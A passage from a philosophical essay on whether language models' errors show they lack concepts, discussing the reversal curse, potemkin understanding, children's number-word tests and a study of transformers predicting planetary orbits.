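Cappelen and Dever suspect that people would do badly too. Someone who follows Tom Cruise's career may remember his mother's name when talking about him, but not recognise her name on its own, because they have never kept track of her. This is plausible for celebrities' parents. Berglund and colleagues report that people find it harder to recall things backwards than forwards, but add that they know of no effect in people as stark as the one in their models. Cappelen and Dever overstate this in a footnote, where they say that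 Berglund and colleagues report psychological data showing the reversal curse in humans.

The stark effect comes from a separate experiment, in which Berglund and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7 per cent of questions in the same order. When the training sentences put the name first and the question gave the description, the model never gave the right name, and it made that name no more probable than a random one. A person who had read 30 versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington would surely do better, even if they had no interest in her.

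However, when the sentence was in the prompt, GPT-3 could reverse it almost every time. The test was easy, since the model could pass by copying the name from the prompt. Even so, a general inability to get from "A is B" to "B is A" is unlikely to explain the failure. The failure seems to come from how the model stores or retrieves what it learns in training. The celebrity experiment also doesn't suggest that GPT-4 lacked the concept of a mother, since it had named hundreds of them.

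Cappelen and Dever's better reply is that a success rate depends on which tasks are counted. An eight-year-old will score very highly on planning if the task is to plan how to eat a sweet, and will score zero if the plan would take longer than a human lifetime to read. A language model will do better than the child on some sets of planning tasks and worse on others. If the test is to do better on all of them, adults would fail it too, because children occasionally outdo them. If the model only has to do better on some, the critic has to say which ones and why, and the argument then depends on where the errors fall rather than how many there are.

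### The reversal curse since 2023

Newer models do much better on real-world facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the original passage up to that point. Of the facts GPT-5 could supply this way, it recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the order of the passage and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

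When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder than the others. They conclude that models have the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one, like a person with a name on the tip of their tongue. This doesn't quite follow, because a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question with a link in only one direction. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and one of the options is Oasis, the model can start from Oasis and recall where the band first played.

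These results also can't show that the curse has gone, because training text may well contain many of the facts in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) avoided this problem by using invented facts. It gave models many facts in both directions, to teach them that the relations could be reversed, but gave the test facts in only one. After ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing direction was still close to zero.

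Training that hides parts of a sentence and makes the model fill them in worked better. It brought accuracy to about 100 per cent on the simplest set of facts, and to between 16.7 and 86.4 per cent on two others, depending on the method. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, so that the model never had to predict it. The networks also seemed to store a fact and its reverse separately, although Coda-Forno and colleagues looked only for simple, linear connections between them.

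Other attempts to fix the reversal curse have partly succeeded. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data of a small model and raised its score on reversals from near zero to 50 per cent. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that can fill in the words of a text in any order, cites recent analyses that still find reversal failures when a network can read in both directions.

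The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) classes the reversal curse as a fundamental failure of reasoning, while Calderon and colleagues class it as a failure of recall. Models succeed when the fact is in the prompt, which fits the recall explanation better. But the experiments with invented facts suggest that ordinary training often never forms the reverse link, in which case the model has nothing stored to recall.

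### Errors that are too wild

Suppose someone says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis. The capital is Jefferson City, but St. Louis is a big city in Missouri, so the mistake is easy to understand. If the person had said "the Andromeda galaxy" or "only on Tuesdays", we would doubt that they had understood the question. Some of ChatGPT's errors look more like this second kind. When asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, it described in detail how a man had walked across at low tide.

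Cappelen and Dever reply that people give wild answers too. A third-grader who is asked for the capital of Missouri may announce that he flew in a helicopter yesterday. They add that wild answers worry us because we can't see what the speaker could have been thinking. The worry goes away if we find out, for example, that the person who said "only on Tuesdays" thought we had asked about their yoga class.

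They offer explanations of this kind for three of ChatGPT's errors.

- In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When the boat was big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the usual solution with several trips. Cappelen and Dever compare it to a student who reads too quickly.
- An early model could rearrange stacks of blocks in only 1 per cent of cases. It may have been able to plan but forgotten where the blocks were.
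- No one has walked across the Channel, so the question about the record has no straight answer. ChatGPT may have such a strong urge to do what people ask that it made one up.

The explanation of the farmer puzzle is the best supported, because ChatGPT put everything in the boat once Cappelen and Dever told it to read carefully and not assume that it knew the puzzle. The warning may have helped too much, though, since it hints that the puzzle has changed. The explanation of the block errors is easy to test by giving the model an updated list of the blocks' positions after every move. If it still couldn't plan, bad memory wasn't the problem. The explanation of the Channel error needs more work. If ChatGPT invents answers to avoid disappointing the user, it should do so mainly when a question has no good answer. If it invents records just as often for races that did take place, the explanation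 is wrong.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare such errors with a familiar human one. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily say "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash and his son needs an operation, but the surgeon refuses because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even in versions where the mother died. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the details are checked. The comparison makes the models' error less strange, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may be less likely to make this mistake with the riddle.

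### Errors on the easiest cases

If someone adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975, they are off by 10, but we still think they can add. If they say that 1 and 1 make 3, we start to wonder whether they can. The second answer is off by only 1, but it is wrong about one of the simplest cases of addition. Critics make the same point about the reversal curse, since hardly any inference is easier than the one from "A is B" to "B is A".

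Cappelen and Dever reply that the cases we find easy may not be easy for a model. Human vision developed in a world where faces stick out, so when we look at the inside of a hollow mask, we see an ordinary face. We don't conclude from this that people can't see, because a hollow mask is outside the conditions that shaped our vision. Language models have no evolutionary history, but their training may set normal conditions of its own, much as past successes set Millikan's Normal conditions. A question that is easy for us could then fall outside a model's normal conditions, as a hollow mask falls outside ours.

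This explains the reversal curse quite well. If training presented a fact in only one order, a question in the opposite order is outside the conditions that shaped the model's recall. Calderon and colleagues found that recall also suffers with rare facts, which presumably appear less often in training data. When given the original passage, Gemini 3 Pro could complete 99.5 per cent of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from obscure ones. Of the facts it could complete, it correctly answered direct and reversed questions about 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the obscure ones.

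The appeal to training can also count against a model. Its training text must contain "1 + 1 = 2" a great many times, so if it got that sum wrong, unfamiliar conditions couldn't explain the error. Even when such an explanation works, it limits what we can credit the system with. The hollow mask illusion shows that people don't have a general ability to see the shape of a face. Similarly, a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son knows less than someone who can do both.

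As with any list of good conditions, the tester has to decide what is normal for a model before the test, here by studying its training data. But developers usually keep this data private, as Grzankowski and colleagues note, so outsiders have to guess what is normal for most commercial models.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching his questioners, who moved very slightly when he reached the right number. Critics of language models often cite Hans. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, for example, argues that a model that seems to plan is only retrieving something close to a plan from its training text.

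Cappelen and Dever answer with an imaginary Clever Mathematician. He makes a few chalk marks, watches the audience's faces, and continues whichever line makes their eyes light up. He proves lemmas this way, then uses them to prove theorems. Unlike Hans, who could never have shown that the order of adding doesn't matter, he can do everything mathematicians do. Cappelen and Dever conclude that at some point he just is a mathematician, with an unusual method. Likewise, retrieving something close to a plan could be a way of planning.

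However, the audience already understands mathematics, so perhaps the room as a whole proves the theorem. To find out, we could ask him to prove something that nobody in the audience could prove. Pfungst did much the same with Hans, who failed when nobody he could see knew the answer. That pattern of errors exposed Hans. A total score couldn't have, since he was usually right.

### What would count as failure?

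A critic can fairly ask what would persuade Cappelen and Dever that a model lacked an ability, since people make errors of every kind and some explanation can nearly always excuse one. Cappelen and Dever deny that they are offering a "blank check" and give ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as an example of a system that fails. ELIZA used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. It could seem attentive, but it had only a few rigid ways of responding. They say language models are so much more flexible that the simulation has become the real thing.

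This rules out ELIZA, but it doesn't help with a flexible system that may lack one particular concept. For such cases, Cappelen and Dever describe a choice, using the example of a safecracker who fails to open a safe. We can go on believing that he can crack safes but sometimes fails, or we can credit him with a narrower ability. If he fails only with biometric locks, the narrower description is useful because a gang can plan around it. If his failures follow no pattern, all we can say is that he can go through the motions of safecracking, which predicts very little. They think there is no general recipe for making the choice.

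Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence against a capacity. Most cases are harder, they argue, because how much a departure from human behaviour matters depends on what we think the capacity essentially involves. They call this the specificity problem. For example, people feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of having a belief, a system without it has no beliefs. But if it merely happens to accompany human beliefs, its absence is not evidence that the system lacks them.

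The safecracker example still suggests a workable test. A claim that a concept is missing, like an excuse, should predict where other errors will occur. Psychologists have used this approach to conclude that some children lack certain number concepts, though nobody doubts that children have minds.

### Children who can count to ten but can't give you four

Many young children can recite the number words up to ten while pointing at one toy for each word. In 1978, Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel argued that children like these already grasp the principles of counting, including the principle that the last number word gives the number of things counted. On their view, children make mistakes because the principles are hard to put into practice.

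Karen Wynn challenged this view in *Children's Understanding of Counting* (1990). In a task psychologists now call Give-N, she asked children of about two and a half to three and a half to give a puppet a certain number of toys from a pile. Some children counted out the toys and were usually right. Others gave one or two toys correctly but grabbed a handful for larger numbers, although they could recite the number words well past the one she had asked for.

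Wynn then followed a group of two- and three-year-olds for seven months. They learned what "one" meant, later "two" and then "three", and after that they seemed to work out how counting gives the meaning of all the other number words they could recite. The process took around a year. Long before it ended, the children knew each number word stood for a particular number. When they saw a picture of one thing and a picture of several, they could pick the right picture for a number word they hadn't learned yet, presumably because they knew it didn't mean "one".

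This is good evidence about particular concepts because the requests differ in little except the number. A child who hands over two toys correctly has understood the game, is willing to play it and can pick up toys. Larger numbers put more strain on memory and attention, but a child who understood counting and lost track would probably start to count, and often end up close to the right number. Children who grab a handful typically don't count at all.

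The scoring also accounts for lucky successes. In a common version, a child knows "two" if they give two toys at least two thirds of the time when asked for two, and rarely give two when asked for another number. A child who always hands over two toys would get every request for two right, but wouldn't pass.

Psychologists have since disputed several parts of this account. Defenders of Gelman and Gallistel objected that Give-N is hard for children who still count unreliably. Mathieu Le Corre and colleagues (2006) therefore gave the same children hard and easy counting tests. With a few exceptions, those who failed the hard tests also failed the easy ones, as we would expect if they didn't yet understand counting.

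Other findings make the line between knowing a number word and not knowing it less clear. David Barner and Asaf Bachrach reported in 2010 that children whom the task classes as knowing only "one" and "two" often know something about "three". In 2022, Elisabet Marchand and colleagues gave children the task twice in one session. The results were reliable overall but very unreliable for some levels. Giving the task once may therefore be enough to show that a child doesn't understand counting in general, but not to show exactly which number words the child knows.

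Many children who pass the task may have learned a procedure for counting out toys without yet understanding that each number word stands for one more than the last. Kathryn Davidson and colleagues (2012) found that many who pass can't say how many toys are in a box after someone adds one, even when they know how many were there before.

### Signature testing

Researchers who study animals call this use of errors signature testing. In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues point out that many different mental processes can produce the same behaviour, so knowing only whether an animal solves a problem doesn't show which process it used. They recommend looking for signatures, which are the errors, biases and limits that one process would produce and the others would not.

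For example, researchers tested New Caledonian crows with a tube that had food on a collapsible platform at the bottom. Dropping a heavy object down the tube released the food. Some crows worked this out without training, seemingly by insight, but *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* reports that they ignored weight when they first found the solution. A crow that understood that the object has to hit the platform with enough force should choose a heavy object over a light one, so these crows probably weren't thinking about force.

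The crows' error rules out one explanation but leaves at least three. A crow may push a stone into the tube as if it were a short stick, find that it can't reach the food, and let go. It may have learned that touching the platform with its beak brings a reward, and extended this to touching it with other things. Or it may understand that contact makes the platform collapse. Choosing between these explanations would take further experiments.

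Signatures can also mislead if they come from a single task. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes a study in which researchers gave 200 pheasant chicks three foraging problems. Chicks that did well on one problem didn't consistently do well on the others, which suggests that the scores mostly reflected how motivated each chick was at the time. A researcher who had used only one problem might have mistaken that motivation for intelligence.

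*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that people who test AI systems should borrow their experimental methods from research on babies and animals. AI systems are easier to test than either in one respect, because researchers can give a model thousands of trials without tiring it, but benchmarks usually waste this advantage by reporting a single score.

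### The same score with opposite verdicts

A single score can leave out a lot of information. In an invented example, two children each do 40 trials of Give-N, ten for each number from one to four, and each gets 24 right.

| | One | Two | Three | Four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 24 of 40 |
| Child B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 24 of 40 |

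Before the test, a psychologist wrote down two hypotheses. On the careless hypothesis, a child knows the numbers "one" to "four" but is so distracted that the chance of a right answer is 0.6 on every trial. On the partial hypothesis, a child knows only "one" and "two" and guesses at "three" and "four", so the chance of a right answer is 0.99 for the first two numbers and 0.2 for the others.

To find how probable each hypothesis makes a child's results, we multiply the probabilities of the 40 answers. On the careless hypothesis, the spread of the errors makes no difference, so the result is the same for both children:

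P(results | careless) = 0.6<sup>24</sup> × 0.4<sup>16</sup> ≈ 2.0 × 10<sup>−12</sup>

On the partial hypothesis, child A has 20 right answers on the known numbers, and 4 right and 16 wrong on the others:

P(A's results | partial) = 0.99<sup>20</sup> × 0.2<sup>4</sup> × 0.8<sup>16</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

Child B has 12 right and 8 wrong on the known numbers, and 12 right and 8 wrong on the others:

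P(B's results | partial) = 0.99<sup>12</sup> × 0.01<sup>8</sup> × 0.2<sup>12</sup> × 0.8<sup>8</sup> ≈ 6.1 × 10<sup>−26</sup>

Dividing one probability by the other gives the strength of the evidence. A's results favour the partial hypothesis by about 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> to 1, and B's favour the careless hypothesis by about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 1. Even if the psychologist had started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the partial hypothesis for A, the results would bring her to about 18,000 to 1 in favour of it.

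The exact ratios mean little. B's is so large mainly because the partial hypothesis allows only a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake on "one" or "two", and B made eight. If we change 0.99 to 0.9, the ratios drop to about 2.7 million to 1 for A and 1 million to 1 for B. The calculation also treats every trial as independent, but if B stopped listening for a few minutes and made five mistakes in a row, those five would be closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Still, with either value, the two children's results strongly support opposite conclusions.

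The calculation compares only the hypotheses we put into it. The careless hypothesis fits B's results, but so does the hypothesis that B knows no number words and copies a friend who is right 60 per cent of the time. Both give a 0.6 chance of success on every trial, so no amount of this kind of data could separate them. To tell them apart, the psychologist would have to test B without the friend in the room.

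She also has to write down the hypotheses before she sees the results. Suppose that after seeing A's results, someone proposes that A was bound to give exactly those 40 answers. This hypothesis gives the results a probability of 1, so they favour it over the partial hypothesis by about 27,000 to 1. Anyone can invent such a hypothesis for any set of answers, just as Kripke's sceptic can always find another function that fits past sums. Another 40 trials would test both hypotheses. The partial hypothesis predicts that A will again do well on "one" and "two" and badly on the rest. The rival either predicts the same 40 answers in the same order, which is very unlikely to happen, or makes no prediction until someone has seen the new results.

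## Models that define a concept but misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model shouldn't get credit for knowing a concept just because it can define it clearly, although a student usually would. They asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme was, and it correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

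They call a failure like this a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. Their study is a useful test of the argument from failure because they state their assumptions formally and break down the errors by task and subject.

### Keystones and potemkins

Let X be all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of "haiku" and possible haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function

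f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, has an interpretation in F<sub>h</sub> that differs from f\*.

No examiner can check every string. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people anyway, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. The person with the 5-8-5 misconception will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a well-chosen question will expose it. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

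if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, only a person with the correct interpretation can answer all the questions in S correctly.

Suppose that people have only three interpretations of "haiku": the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and "any poem with three lines". A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only people with the correct interpretation will reject it. But if that poem were about winter, a machine that rejected every poem about winter would also pass.

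A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation of a concept agrees with the correct interpretation f\* on a keystone set but differs from it elsewhere. Each string on which it differs is a potemkin. Passing the keystone questions would show that a model understands the concept if models could have only the interpretations that people have, or, more weakly, if no wrong interpretation a model could have would pass those questions. If models can misunderstand concepts in other ways, we can infer less from a good exam result. A model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should still score about 95 per cent on another sample, but we can't conclude that it will use the concepts correctly in other tasks.

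### Seven models and 32 concepts

For the experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues took a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2 per cent of them correct. They then looked at how well models used the concepts they had defined correctly, in three tasks:

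- **Classifying:** saying whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- **Generating:** producing an instance that meets certain constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one.

The potemkin rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The last two are ordinary error rates, so models got 40 per cent of those tasks wrong. For classifying, the researchers doubled the error rate so that pure guessing, which gets half the examples wrong, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified 27.5 per cent of the examples, not 55 per cent. The doubling makes some sense, because a model that knew 45 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would also get 27.5 per cent wrong.

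The main results table in the published paper gives the overall rate for classifying as 0.44. This looks like a misprint, because the seven models' rates average 0.55, which is also the figure in the paper's appendix and in the first preprint. A few other scores differ by 0.01 between the versions. More importantly, Mancoridis and colleagues wrote in the preprint that an accurate definition of a haiku would make us confident that a person understood the concept, but in the published version they added a requirement for a few examples. The experiment still used only the definition.

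The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. On average, models did so for 19 per cent of concepts when the keystone was only a definition, and for 40 per cent when it included four classifications. The researchers call this a modest gain. But the test is demanding, since someone who was right 95 per cent of the time would answer all ten questions correctly only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60).

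All seven models came out by early 2025, so these figures describe an older generation of models, and newer ones may do much better.

### Where the errors fall

The overall rates don't show a pattern in the results by subject. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in each subject, averaged over the seven models, without the doubling.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
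| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Models were best at classifying examples of concepts from game theory and worst at generating them. The reverse was true for psychological biases. This pattern holds even if we double the figures for classifying. Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of biases, but it misclassified 31 per cent of the examples it was given. If it lacked the concept of, say, the sunk cost fallacy, we would expect it to have trouble writing examples too.

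Some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. The examples of biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of a panel of three psychologists. In one post, a man worries because his girlfriend never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives, and sensible people could disagree about that.

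In game theory, a model might have to invent a 3 × 3 payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Inventing such a table requires a lot of checking as well as an understanding of the concept. Gemini 2.0 failed every game theory task that involved generating examples, but it correctly classified 82 per cent of the examples in that subject.

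Several of the literary techniques depend on how words sound, which a model has to work out from text. When GPT-4o was asked to complete a haiku's first line, which had to end in "man", it wrote "Old", giving the line two syllables instead of five. It may have miscounted the syllables or failed to apply its own definition. We could find out by asking it how many syllables "Old man" has.

These auxiliary factors don't explain all the errors. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples that models had to classify, so the labels are probably reliable, and the task didn't require models to construct anything. Models still got 21 per cent wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is perhaps the most worrying result in the study, although DeepSeek-R1 got only 9 per cent wrong.

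### Do people apply what they can define?

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o's combination of answers about the poem is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". They assume that people who can define a concept can use it, but they didn't test people on the same tasks.

For many concepts, a person can know the definition without being able to apply it. Someone can learn a botanist's definition of a beech and still not be able to pick one out in a wood. A medical student may be able to define a heart murmur long before she can recognise one through a stethoscope. Students also memorise definitions for exams, so teachers set problems as well to test whether they can apply them.

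The researchers reply that their tasks aren't too hard for people, and give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of these are convincing. Asked for a slant rhyme, a pair of words that almost rhyme, one model offered "glow" and "leather". But GPT-4o's "soft" almost rhymes with "frost", the last word of the poem's second line, so the model may have matched the wrong pair of lines, as a person in a hurry might.

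A fair comparison would require giving the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly. If those people disagreed with the panel about 30 per cent of the Reddit posts, the models' 35 per cent would be unremarkable. If they misclassified only 2 per cent of the game theory examples, the models' 21 per cent would be strong evidence of a difference between the models and people.

The formal definition also relies on the perfect-use criterion, which people don't meet either. For f to equal f\*, it has to agree with f\* on every string, so a single error makes a model's interpretation incorrect. If F<sub>h</sub> includes every pattern of answers that people actually give, it includes the answers of people who define a haiku correctly and later miscount a line, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. If F<sub>h</sub> leaves out such slips, we should leave out models'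 slips too before we call their errors potemkins. The overall error rate doesn't measure how many of the errors were slips.

Mancoridis and colleagues could fix this by allowing a small error rate, ε. A set of questions would then be a keystone if people who answer them correctly go on to make errors at a rate of at most ε. This would make the claim about people testable, and we might find that any reasonable ε is below 27.5 per cent on yes-or-no questions. The researchers could also separate slips from misunderstandings by asking each question several times, since a slip is less likely to recur.

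These objections do not undermine their more modest conclusion. The models tested often defined a concept correctly and then misused it, which is a good reason not to infer a general ability to use a concept from a correct definition, even if people turn out to have the same weakness. Definitions of "haiku", for example, are common in training text, so a model could learn to repeat one without learning to apply it.

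### When a model rejects its own example

A model that misuses a concept might have a slightly different concept that it uses consistently, like the person who thinks haikus have 5-8-5 syllables. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. They then showed each model its own examples in a new conversation and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept. If a model offered "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later denied that they were one, the researchers counted this as incoherent.

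A model's rejection of its own examples is better evidence than the error rates in one way, because it doesn't depend on an answer key. The person with the 5-8-5 misconception would write 5-8-5 poems, accept them later, and get a perfect score for coherence. Smith, who never carries when he adds, would also get a perfect score if we asked him to check his own sums. A model that rejects its own examples is harder to describe as having an unusual concept.

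The average incoherence score was 0.22. Because this score is also doubled, it means that models gave inconsistent answers about 11 per cent of the examples. Much of the inconsistency came from GPT-4o, at 32 per cent, and Claude 3.5, at 31 per cent. The other seven models averaged about 5 per cent, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were at 1 and 2 per cent. The results therefore don't support a general claim that language models' concepts are incoherent. On game theory, though, Claude 3.5's answers were inconsistent 52 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

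Disagreeing with yourself can be evidence that you have a concept. Someone who draws a hand badly and then sees that it looks wrong knows what a hand looks like. GPT-4o was right that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so its mistake in the poem doesn't suggest that it lacked the concept of rhyme. There would be more reason to doubt that a model had the concept if it produced a good example and then rejected it. The incoherence score doesn't distinguish these two cases, and doing so would require an answer key.

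Incoherence is also a problem for the formal framework. An interpretation gives each string a single value, but a model that offers "time and mine" as a slant rhyme and then rejects it has treated the same string as both valid and invalid, so no single function f describes its behaviour. Mancoridis and colleagues could use one function for what a model writes and another for what it accepts, but they would then have to say which function shows what concept the model has.

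Their last test needs no human grading. When a model correctly answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it has to write five related questions. It answers each one, writes a second answer with a subtle error, and then grades both answers. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then graded that answer as wrong.

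The grades differed from what the researchers expected 31 per cent of the time, which they report as a potemkin rate of 0.62. They argue that this is a lower bound, because each mismatch means the model has misunderstood something, whether the answer or the grade is wrong, and the test misses mistakes that the model then marks as correct.

But a model can disagree with itself without misunderstanding the concept. The instructions tell it to reject an answer unless the reasoning is also completely correct, so it may reject a right answer because the explanation is badly worded. It may also fail to put a real error into the second answer, and then be marked down for rightly accepting it. The 31 per cent is therefore a better measure of how often models fail to grade themselves as expected than of how often they misunderstand a concept. The two automated tests also rank models very differently.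 For example, o3-mini disagreed with itself on 1 per cent of its examples in the first test but failed 33 per cent of the time in the second, while Claude 3.5's rate fell from 31 per cent to 18. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, we would expect their results to agree more.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also acts on cannonballs and tides. In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them.

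They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets at regular intervals. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G m<sub>1</sub> m<sub>2</sub> / d<sup>2</sup>

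where G is a constant, m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, and d is the distance between them. A network that had already worked out something like this law should need only a few examples to predict forces well. Instead, its predictions were poor. The researchers also had a program search for a formula that fitted the predictions. It found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one when they used a different part of the data.

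Their reasoning is that what a learner concludes from a few examples reveals what it already assumes, which they call its inductive bias. They measure this with an "inductive bias probe", which, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't read the model's activations. It fine-tunes the model on many small, made-up datasets and looks at how the model extends each one to new cases. In the simplest version, every situation is in one of a limited number of states, and the dataset gives each state the label 0 or 1. The researchers then calculate

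R = P(same answer | same state)

D = P(different answers | different states)

A model that has learned what the states are should score highly on both R and D. A model that always answers 0 would have a perfect R but a D of 0. For orbits, where the states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues used a more general version that compares the network with an ideal learner that is given the planets' true states. The network's inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics was low.

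Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that relied on the board would treat those sequences alike. But the models tended to group sequences by which moves were legal next. This complicates the evidence from Othello-GPT, because a network may contain states that track the board and still not rely on them when it learns a new task.

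The orbit study is a cleaner argument from failure than the potemkin study. It concerns one concept, gravitational force, and nobody disputes the correct answers. The failure also forms a pattern, since a network that knew Newton's law but made random errors should give forces scattered around that law, whatever part of the data it was using. (Large random errors could still lead the formula search astray, so the probe's result is important independent support.)

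The conclusion is narrow, however. Kepler didn't have Newton's law either, but he did have the concept of a planet. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team was asking whether AI systems have got from predictions to an understanding of the world "so far", not whether they are capable of it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure largely to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token that started training with its own random vector. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together in space, and did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the trained vectors, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, the network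 couldn't calculate d, which it needed to calculate the force.

They then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. It learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. They report that it developed internal representations of Newtonian force when they also limited it to the most recent positions.

There is a good reason why a short memory would help. If Δt is a short time, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two:

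r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM / d<sup>3</sup>) r(t) Δt<sup>2</sup>

Here r is the planet's position measured from the sun, and M is the sun's mass. The last term is the effect of gravity. A network given only two positions has to compute this term to predict the third accurately, but one given a long stretch of the orbit can continue the ellipse without computing it.

Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can learn about force, but not that the original network had done so. A confusing question can hide a concept that a model has, but the bins affected what the network learned, so they explain why it lacked the law. This also fits Shea's and Millikan's theories, because if a network can succeed by continuing ellipses, nothing in training selects for a state that represents force.

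### What the standards of possession imply

The table applies the standards for having a concept to both studies. For the orbit network, the concept is gravitational force.

| Standard | Models that define a concept but misapply it | The orbit network |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect use | They lack it after one error | Lacks it |
| Correct use under good conditions | They lack it if the errors remain when the labels are clear and the task is simple | Lacks it, if the few examples of forces were a fair test |
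| Peacocke's possession conditions | They lack it if they don't find the defining inferences compelling | Lacks it, if the condition includes inferring force from distance |
| Fodor's ability to think about the thing as such | Errors don't settle it | Not settled, but the changing laws are evidence against it |
| Evans's generality constraint | They lack it if they can't combine it with other concepts in simple cases | Lacks it, if no part of the network represents force in every solar system |
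| Burge's deference to a community | They may have it, if they can defer to experts | Doesn't apply, because the network learned from no community of speakers |
| Millikan's fallible ability | They may have it, if they have partly learned to reidentify the thing | Probably lacks it, because its training didn't require it to keep track of force |

Burge's patient was wrong about the definition of arthritis but used the word correctly in most cases, whereas a model with potemkin understanding gives the right definition of a concept but misapplies it in many cases. If deference is enough for having a concept, a model that can't reliably recognise a haiku could still have the concept of one by deferring to people who can.

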